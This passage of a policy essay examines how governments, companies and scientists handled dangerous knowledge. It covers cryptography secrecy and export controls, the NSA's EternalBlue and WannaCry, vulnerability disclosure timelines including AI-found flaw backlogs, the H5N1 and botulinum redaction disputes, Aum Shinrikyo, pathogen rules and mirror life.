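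By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, raised security concerns about two, and resolved both with their authors. But Pierce judged in 1984 that the system had failed, because most of the researchers it was meant for were ignoring it. That seems too harsh for the early period, since the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA complained that journals reviewed papers at the same time it did, so a radical breakthrough might be published before the agency could react. Inman later said that the reviews continued for about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses of cryptography multiplied. Much like Gregory Breit's wartime committee on fission, the system had depended on a few dozen people who mostly knew one another.

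### How long two secrets lasted

British and American insiders had already made two of the period's most important discoveries. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, conceived of public-key encryption in 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a variant of RSA in 1973. GCHQ kept both secret until December 1997. In Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted that the British had a claim to parallel invention.

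The other discovery was differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking many ciphers. An attacker has a machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way, then studies how the outputs differ. Some output differences occur more often than they would by chance, and over enough pairs these patterns reveal parts of the key. Coppersmith (1994) disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that his team at IBM had known the method by 1974, while designing the cipher that became the US government's standard for unclassified data. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the method secret to preserve an American advantage in codebreaking.

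| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| RSA or a close variant | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | about 1990 | about 16 years |

British secrecy seems to have achieved very little. Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ's mathematicians did not see their invention as a solution to the problem of distributing keys and never thought of digital signatures, because military users did not have the problems of strangers doing business. Even in 1981 the NSA's lecturer doubted that public-key encryption was the future, though the agency later used RSA's technique in its secure telephones. Outsiders saw the method's value sooner, and after 1977 anyone could read about it, so continued silence could not protect it. According to LinuxSecurity's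 *GCHQ's Role In Advancing Public Key Cryptography For Online Security*, GCHQ also kept quiet to hide how closely it worked with the NSA.

Secrecy about differential cryptanalysis probably achieved more. For up to 16 years, American codebreakers had a powerful tool that foreign cipher designers may not have known to guard against, although no public record shows how often the codebreakers used it. IBM had also strengthened DES against it without explaining why, so DES users were protected. Breaking DES this way is impractical because it takes more than 100 trillion chosen messages encrypted on the victim's own machine. Users of other ciphers got no such help. After the Japanese company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL in the 1980s, researchers used these ideas to break versions of it.

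The silence also made people distrust the NSA. Because IBM would not publish its design rules, many people suspected a hidden trapdoor in DES. They were wrong about the trapdoor but right that the NSA had wanted a weaker cipher. Johnson's history shows that the agency and IBM compromised on a 56-bit key, and according to Stanford Magazine, the NSA had asked for 48 bits instead of 64. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try. In 1979 Inman called the charge of weakening DES "totally false". His denial was misleading at best, and so went beyond withholding information. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days.

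Demand probably explains why the intervals differ. Businesses clearly needed a way to distribute keys, while few outsiders knew that a general attack on ciphers was possible. Three dates can't establish how long secrets typically last, and they may make that time look too short, because the table can't include secrets that nobody has yet rediscovered or released.

### Whether the predicted losses occurred

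The NSA was right that strong encryption would spread. Johnson cites a 1994 study that counted 1,952 products in 33 countries. But Inman told Stanford Magazine that foreigners adopted encryption much more slowly than he had expected, so the damage was smaller than he had feared. Hellman added that people who do use good encryption often make mistakes that let an intelligence agency in.

This is the best public evidence, but it is thin, because records of a target going silent would be classified and Inman was recalling events more than 30 years old. Still, he had little reason to understate a danger he had staked his reputation on. The losses may also have come later, once encryption was built into ordinary phones and websites. By 2014, after seeing thieves steal parts of the F-35 fighter's design, Inman thought he should have asked how quickly academics could get encryption to American companies.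 In December 2026 the NSA itself was issuing guidance on better encryption, though Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, found the guidance unclear.

### Export controls and the ciphers they weakened

After failing to control research, the government relied on controlling products. Through most of the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad, while software with 40-bit keys was much easier to export. Many companies therefore sold a strong version at home and a weak one overseas, and web servers were built to support both.

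Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge held that computer source code is speech. A divided appeals panel agreed in May 1999 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and authors had no prompt access to a court. Fifteen years earlier, Pierce had called the lack of court review a fatal defect. But the appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and in January 2000 the government relaxed the rules. As with the hydrogen bomb article, the dispute ended before a higher court settled the constitutional question.

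Some browsers and websites still supported the weak ciphers after the policy ended. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which let someone who controlled part of the connection between a browser and a website force them to use an old export-grade 512-bit RSA key. Breaking such a key took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. Logjam, announced that May, similarly forced connections to use a weak version of the key-exchange method that Diffie and Hellman had invented. After a week of preparation, its discoverers could break individual connections in about a minute, and they estimated that 7% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

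Both teams showed that the attacks worked but documented no thefts. The export rules were supposed to keep foreigners' messages readable. Fifteen years after the government relaxed them, the rules still left Americans exposed too, including visitors to the NSA's public website.

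## The NSA exploit behind WannaCry and the timing of vulnerability disclosure

The NSA gathers some of its intelligence by exploiting mistakes in ordinary software. A vulnerability is a mistake that an outsider can use to attack a computer, and an exploit is a program that carries out the attack. The software's maker can usually fix the mistake with an update, or patch, but only after learning about it. An agency that finds a vulnerability in Windows can therefore keep it secret and use it for spying, or tell Microsoft and help protect everyone who uses Windows, including its own government.

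### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The NSA kept a Windows flaw secret for about five years and exploited it with a tool called EternalBlue. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, drawing on a Washington Post report, quotes a former official who called the resulting intelligence "unreal". Another former employee said that if a target discovered the exploit and used it against the United States, the entire Defense Department would be vulnerable. According to Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017), some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should reveal it to Microsoft, but the agency kept using it.

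Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers got hold of EternalBlue and other NSA tools. According to Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, NSA officials learned of the theft and privately warned Microsoft, which wrote a patch.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch for the Windows versions it still supports | 0 |
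| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry starts to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya starts to spread | 105 |

WannaCry was ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. It copied itself from machine to machine without anyone clicking a link or file. SC Magazine counted more than 300,000 infected computers, and Fortune (2017) reported infections in at least 150 countries. The risk-modelling firm Cyence put the worldwide cost at about $4 billion. British hospitals cancelled some 19,000 appointments, and the Department of Health later estimated the cost to the health service at £92 million. NotPetya began in Ukraine, in a tampered update to accounting software, then crippled companies such as the shipping line Maersk. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that the White House put its damage at more than $10 billion.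 These totals are rough, since they consist largely of lost business. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticized governments for stockpiling software flaws they could not keep secret, and compared the leak to a theft of Tomahawk missiles. But Microsoft had released a patch in March, two months before WannaCry struck. The antivirus company Kaspersky found that about 98% of the infected computers it could observe ran Windows 7, which the patch covered. Most of these computers were vulnerable because nobody had installed it.

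Disclosure around 2012 would still have helped. Over five years, people replace computers and install later updates that include the earlier repairs, so far fewer machines would have been open to attack in 2017. Disclosure would not have protected people who never update. It might also have led to an earlier attack, because a skilled attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what a patch repairs. The NSA would also have lost whatever intelligence the exploit gave it in those five years, and outsiders cannot judge how valuable that was.

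The late warning also did some good. If the NSA had stayed silent, the Shadow Brokers would have published a working exploit for which Windows users had no patch. But the agency did not tell the public how serious the flaw was. Before the leak it had a reason not to, since a public warning would have drawn attackers' attention to the patch. The leak on 14 April removed that reason, four weeks before WannaCry.

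### How the US government decides which flaws to keep

US agencies have had a procedure for deciding whether to disclose security flaws since about 2010, but Techdirt concluded that the NSA submitted the EternalBlue flaw to it only when it could no longer prevent a leak. In November 2017 the White House published a revised charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. Under the charter, an agency that learns of a flaw the public doesn't know about submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other agencies. A board from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security, tries to agree on whether to tell the product's maker, and votes if it can't. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council's staff process. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it must review that decision every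 year.

The board weighs four kinds of interest, or "equities":

- For defence, it asks how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely adversaries are to learn of the flaw, and whether users would actually install a patch.
- For intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, it asks how useful the flaw is and whether the government could get the same results another way.
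- For commerce, it considers how companies would react if they learned that the government had known.
- For foreign relations, it considers the same question about allies.

The charter favours disclosure unless the government can demonstrate an overriding interest in using the flaw, but it doesn't say how much weight each criterion should get. Two conscientious boards could therefore apply the same criteria to the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue and reach opposite decisions. Because Windows runs nearly everywhere, the flaw was both extremely dangerous to leave open and extremely useful for spying.

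The public can check very little of this. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists 39 disclosures for fiscal year 2023. Agencies had first submitted ten of these flaws in earlier years, so the yearly review does sometimes change the outcome. The appendix gives the number patched as "unknown", and the law does not require a public count of the flaws the government kept. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out that this was the first such appendix, although the law had called for them since 2018, and that agencies can exclude some flaws from review.

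### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret protects nobody once an adversary finds it too, so the case for secrecy depends heavily on how often that happens. Two research teams tried to measure this in 2017 and got very different estimates.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examines data on about 200 exploits from a private group that develops them. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016, and all relied on flaws that were not public when the group started using them. Ablon and Bogart checked which flaws had since become public. An exploit and its flaw lasted an average of 6.9 years before public disclosure. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical year, and less than 1% in a typical 90-day period.

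In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris instead used software makers' public records of more than 4,300 serious flaws in the Firefox and Chromium browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted how often a second person independently reported the same flaw, and put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year.

The gap comes mostly from which discoveries each team could see. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as found again only if it became public, so they missed any spy agency or criminal who found it and kept quiet. Their figure probably underestimates the danger. Herr and colleagues studied popular products whose makers often pay for reports, so many people search the same code with similar tools. Their data also included only flaws that somebody had found and chosen to report, so a flaw that only one secretive group could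 find would never appear. Their figure is probably too high for the flaws that intelligence agencies value most.

The NSA used EternalBlue for about five years. If the yearly rate of rediscovery stayed constant, the chance that somebody else would find a flaw in that time would be 25% at RAND's rate and between 56% and 67% at the other team's. But neither study covers theft, which is how the Shadow Brokers apparently got the tool.

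### Reporting first and publishing later

Researchers outside government usually take a middle course called coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the software's maker and set a deadline for a patch. The maker releases the patch, users get some time to install it, and then the researcher publishes the technical details so that other engineers can learn from them. If the deadline passes without a patch, the researcher normally publishes anyway, so the maker has a reason to fix the flaw quickly.

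The waiting period, called an embargo, lets those at risk protect themselves before the flaw is made public. Ninety days became the usual limit. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, cuts this to seven days in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Unlike the flaw the NSA kept secret, an embargoed flaw is known to the people who can repair it, and everyone involved agrees from the start when the secrecy will end.

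One of the longest embargoes, at seven months, covered Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of most modern processors that could let one program read another's data. Project Zero reported them to chipmakers on 1 June 2017. Fixing them required changes to chips' internal software, operating systems and cloud services, so the participants agreed to keep the flaws secret until 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and began to guess the reason, much as Soviet physicists had drawn conclusions from missing papers. The companies then published on 3 January, six days early, when the main operating systems had patches ready or nearly ready.

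This success had limits. Two other research teams had independently found Meltdown before publication, and a team with worse intentions could have done the same. The embargo also left out people who needed to prepare. Intel did not tell the US government's computer emergency team until the news was public, and many smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws from the press. Project Zero has made only five exceptions to its deadlines in twelve years.

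### More flaws than anyone can fix

Coordinated disclosure depends on researchers finding flaws slowly enough for makers to repair them. In 2026, AI models found flaws faster than makers could repair them. That April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview in place of a public release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks, and some volunteer maintainers of open-source software asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

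Anthropic (2026) uses a public dashboard to track the flaws its models find in open-source software. The counts for 2 November 2026 show where the backlog is.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

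Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports directly, without an outside check and in some cases at their own request, so the stages do not form a strict sequence.

Critics use a lower number of repairs. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a count that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck made from the dashboard's ledger of individual findings. Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whatever its status in the ledger. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

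The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) stresses that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, while Anthropic's models produced nearly 12,000 new findings. Anthropic's broader count of patches rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629, but the backlog grew quickly by either measure.

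Some of the backlog may not be worth fixing. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six were of low severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic are known to have been exploited. Few of them may have been useful to attackers, or disclosure may have worked and the patches arrived first.

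AI has sped up repair less than discovery. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to patch six serious flaws under varied conditions. The models seldom produced a complete repair that left the rest of the program working as before. They often closed one route to the flaw and left others open. Organizations that own their code and pay engineers to maintain it do better. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

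Anthropic's ledger also lets the company admit that a secret exists without revealing it. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the details. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that they match the hash. This proves only that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash, and by September the company had updated the ledger just twice.

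### What fast discovery does to fixed deadlines

If one model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so a flaw that might once have stayed secret for years may now stay secret for weeks. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,650 in November, which VulnCheck reads as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. Some of the duplicates may be repeated findings by Anthropic's own models, but Garrity identified 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

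Project Zero and Anthropic responded in November 2026 by shortening their deadlines. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero will cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate.

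Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about what to do after a patch comes out. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full details, so that users have time to install the patch. Project Zero has dropped its own 30-day allowance because AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, and Silvanovich argues that the delay gives users a false sense of secrecy. If that is right, users can no longer count on the 59 days that Windows users had before WannaCry, and their remaining protection is to install patches faster or temporarily switch off the vulnerable feature. Anthropic's delay still makes sense against attackers who lack a capable model or the skill to use one.

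Software makers told Project Zero that suddenly shortening disclosure deadlines would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also warned that engineers might fix a minor flaw with a deadline before a worse one that had none, or give up on deadlines they could not meet. Project Zero phased in its change partly for these reasons. Deadlines are harder to meet when many reports arrive at once. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, well within a 30-day deadline, but a volunteer who received ten such reports together and handled them one at a time would need 20 weeks. Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending many reports, and allows more time for flaws that are unusually hard to fix. A weakness in the mathematics behind a cipher is even harder to deal with because there is no patch for it.

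Sending reports more slowly protects maintainers, but it leaves them unaware of the flaws not yet reported. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws they have not yet reported, because they lack the staff. The new deadlines do not apply to these flaws, since they are counted from the day the maintainer receives a report.

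## Bird flu papers, a redacted toxin gene and mirror life

Software makers can often fix a flaw within weeks of hearing about it, but when biologists discover how a virus could become more dangerous, a new vaccine takes months or years to develop and then has to reach people. Health officials in many countries may also need the same details that an attacker would want. Since 2011, biologists have tried several times to keep such details from the public while still getting them to the people who need them.

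### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu was devastating bird populations but rarely infected people. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites 577 laboratory-confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. Scientists disputed the true fatality rate. The virologist Peter Palese argued that the count missed mild infections, while others defended an estimate of 30% to 80%. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, and nobody knew whether it ever could.

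Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each reported altered bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. Fouchier had already announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and he called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

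US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on research open to misuse, to review both papers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal authority over publication. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Authorized researchers would still get those details. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the vote was unanimous.

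The board wanted to warn the world that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus while keeping the method secret. This has the same weakness as announcing that a cipher can be broken. Once other laboratories knew the work was possible, they could probably have repeated it, though more slowly without the details. Two groups had reached similar results at about the same time, using techniques that the board itself called well known.

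In January 2012 flu researchers also announced a pause in this kind of research, and about 40 of them took part. The pause was meant to last 60 days, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that it lasted a year.

### Why the board reversed itself

At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to look at revised versions of the papers. In March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

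NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New evidence from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials spot dangerous strains and choose vaccines. The majority also feared that other countries would think the United States was hiding useful health information and share less of their own.

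The six dissenters read the same manuscript and concluded that Fouchier's virus did spread through the air and seemed as harmful as the original strain. They thought the benefits would come slowly, if at all. Existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread, and wild viruses might evolve differently. In that case, watching for the laboratory mutations could distract health officials from more important ones.

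Board members have also given a less scientific reason for the reversal. Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international way to send the details to people who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on". Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, some of them current or former board members, wrote in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (2013) that officials had told the board the papers had to be published whole or not at all, because of export controls and other factors. Export rules generally exempt openly published research, but a scientist who sends unpublished details to selected foreigners may need a licence. The exemption therefore favoured publishing the details openly over sharing them with a limited group.

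The board's first recommendation depended on a system of managed access that did not exist. Without it, redaction would have kept the mutations from the people with the most use for them, health officials in the countries where H5N1 was circulating. Both sides of the board asked the government to build such a system. They also wanted officials to review risky experiments before laboratories ran them, because by the time a manuscript reaches a journal, the laboratory and the journal's reviewers already have the knowledge.

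Both papers appeared in 2012, and no publicly known attack has used either. That does not show that the majority was right, because very few groups have ever attempted a biological attack.

### The toxin that needed no new antitoxin

In October 2013 a team at the California Department of Public Health withheld a toxin's genetic sequence without waiting for a government system. Stephen Arnon and his colleagues had studied bacteria from a baby with botulism and reported the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles an antitoxin in case of an attack. The available antitoxins did not work against the new type in the team's tests, so the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers without the sequence. The journal planned to add it once somebody had developed an antitoxin.

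Casadevall and colleagues praised the journal for doing what the board had first proposed for H5N1, but they asked who would count as a responsible scientist, how such people would get the sequence, and when the secrecy would end. The journal had no way to settle these questions. One of its reviewers had thought immediate release too risky but had advised the team to wait a year or two and then publish everything, because the papers had little value without the sequence. Fouchier made a similar point when he asked the reporter Helen Branswell, "Why rush now?" The editors replied that they felt obliged to tell other scientists promptly.

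In practice, Arnon decided who got access. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014), based partly on internal emails, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked him for the bacterial strain in 2011. In May 2012 officials from several agencies met him and asked for it so they could test antitoxins and vaccines. The CDC received it in January 2014. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Germany, asked for at least part of the sequence, which he said would have helped laboratories worldwide diagnose patients. Rummel recalled that Arnon told him to search the internet for Iran and botulinum toxin.

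Less than a year after getting the strain, the CDC found that the stockpiled antitoxin worked. NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported the result that December. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the CDC's early findings, published the sequence the same month. The toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, guessed that the California team had used an older and less potent antitoxin.

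For 14 months after the papers appeared, other scientists could not check the claim or design diagnostic tests because the sequence was not public. The government's laboratories waited more than two years for the strain, which was worse because only they could test the national stockpile against it. If Arnon had been right about the danger, the harm would have been even greater, because the country would have lost those years of work on a new antitoxin.

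Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, defended the public redaction in a 2015 commentary described by CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota. But he thought the team should have distributed the strain sooner and shared the sequence confidentially with vetted laboratories, which instead had to determine it again themselves. He suggested that in future a neutral third party could hold such data, or the withholding could have a fixed end date. Arnon's team was competing with the scientists it turned away, a conflict of interest that a third party would have removed.

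The public was also misinformed about who had made the decision. The California department told journalists that federal agencies had asked for the secrecy, and later admitted this was untrue. The journal's commentary said that a government committee had reviewed and approved the manuscripts. A federal health official replied in Korch (2014), *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, that the government had never seen them, had no power to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence.

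### What would-be attackers lacked

Both redaction plans assumed that published details would greatly help an attacker make a weapon. The best evidence on this comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that ran the largest known biological weapons programme outside any government. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton studied the programme in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), partly by interviewing members in prison. The cult had millions of dollars, its own facilities and a programme head with graduate training in virology. Between 1990 and 1995 it repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, apparently without harming anyone. But its attacks with the nerve gas sarin killed 20 people.

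Bleek concludes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult had so many problems that solving any one of them would probably not have been enough. He particularly emphasizes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing a task and can't easily learn from a text. The cult's virologist had little experience with bacteria. Danzig told reporters that biological work takes "a hands-on feel", according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

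If skill is the main obstacle, withholding a paper's details does little to stop amateurs, who could not have used them. It does more to stop people who have the skill but lack the finding, such as a trained microbiologist or a state laboratory. Bleek warns against generalizing from the cult, which is a single and very odd case. The cult also failed through carelessness, and a more competent group might succeed.

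Information can also help attackers by drawing their attention to a weapon, which is known as an attention hazard. In a memo of 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, wrote of biological and chemical weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The Western officials who did so had been trying to protect the public. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* suggests that one source may have been a 1997 television appearance in which the US defense secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar to show how little anthrax could kill half of Washington. George Tenet, a former CIA director, thought instead that the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway had inspired al-Qaeda.

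Zawahiri had been reading Western books on the subject, but he thought that finding a specialist would be faster, safer and cheaper than studying. His group largely failed to recruit the scientists it wanted. After his followers' repeated failures, Aum's leader suspected that Americans were exaggerating the threat in their warnings to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

The memo counts against the NSABB's first proposal, which was to publish the alarming conclusion and withhold the method. Alarming conclusions had attracted al-Qaeda's interest, and it lacked people who could have carried out a method. But health officials cannot prepare for a pandemic that nobody has warned them about. The memo is a better argument against dramatic television appearances than against sober warnings to people who can act on them.

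### Controlling the pathogens themselves

Governments can also control dangerous organisms, much as they control plutonium and enriched uranium. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by mail using a false letterhead. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors convicted him of wire fraud. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes how Congress responded with rules on the transfer of listed pathogens. After someone killed five people with anthrax letters in 2001, Congress extended the rules to possession and required security checks on anyone with access.

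In 2010 four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on how the laws of 2001 and 2002 had affected research. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, and compared them with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. Morse gives their figures for papers per million dollars of US research funding.

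| Organism | Before the laws | After the laws | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the unregulated bacterium, *Klebsiella*, also became more expensive, so the rules cannot explain the whole rise. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure leaves an increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. These figures probably still overstate the effect of the rules, because the government spent heavily on biodefence after the anthrax letters, and new laboratories and vaccine development cost a lot without quickly producing papers. Morse, who worked at the CDC and helped design the original rules, also cautions that the rules were not the only cause.

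Some of the harms critics predicted did not happen. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports neither a mass exodus of American scientists nor a takeover of the field by a few institutions. The number of papers grew, though more researchers entered and left the field than before. The controls therefore seem to have made research less efficient without stopping it.

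Nobody has a comparable measure of the benefit. The rules make it harder to do what Harris did, but many of the listed organisms occur in nature, and a trained person might isolate one without ordering anything. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because nobody can dig up plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

### A public warning about mirror life

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called in *Science* for a halt to any effort to create mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognize it, so it could infect people, animals and plants and spread without the usual checks. None exists, and experts think it could take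 decades to make one.

The scientists first discussed the danger in small private meetings, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, and then published their warning with a 299-page technical report. Leo Szilard had tried the alternative, secrecy, with the neutron measurements in 1939, but his plan failed because one laboratory refused to join. Preventing mirror life requires restraint from every capable laboratory for as long as the danger lasts, and scientists and funders are unlikely to give up a promising line of research without hearing the reason.

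*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for governments. It calls secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing" because the materials and skills are available around the world and hiding the work might make other countries suspect a weapons programme. It recommends that the United States share its risk assessments, especially with China, and promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects that someone else is trying.

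Public warnings can attract the wrong people, as Zawahiri's memo shows. The risk seems smaller for mirror life because nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, and a terrorist group that could not grow ordinary bacteria lacks the ability to build an entirely new kind. A government with large laboratories is a more plausible worry. According to Kalra and colleagues, one reason someone might pursue mirror life is the belief that it could be a controllable weapon.

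Some of the scientists behind the warning had worked towards mirror life themselves before deciding against it. They believe nobody is now actively trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, though Kalra and colleagues note that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. Two American funders, Renaissance Philanthropy and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have ruled out paying for attempts to make such organisms, and a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, ECOticias reports.

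Researchers still disagree about how much related work to restrict. Mirror versions of individual proteins last longer in the body and may make good drugs, but research on them also supplies parts for a mirror cell. In September 2025, Ting Zhu asked in a *Nature* commentary whether research on mirror-image molecules should stop, and the journal reported that the debate was growing. In February 2026, the WHO recommended continuing to study useful mirror molecules but prohibiting mirror organisms that can reproduce, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, and regulating the underlying technologies later.

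Governments have moved more slowly. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) reported that no government had yet set out a policy response. Much of the expert discussion also originates with the people who wrote the warning. They convene meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which also asked the US National Academies to hold their workshop on the subject. That doesn't make the assessments wrong, but a government considering a ban would do well to commission its own.

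### Tiered access to data on DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous organism or toxin. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and their colleagues found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that the software often missed. They did not make the proteins, so they did not establish how many would have been harmful. The Tech (2025) reports that when Horvitz took the first findings to a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the National Security Council advised against circulating them.

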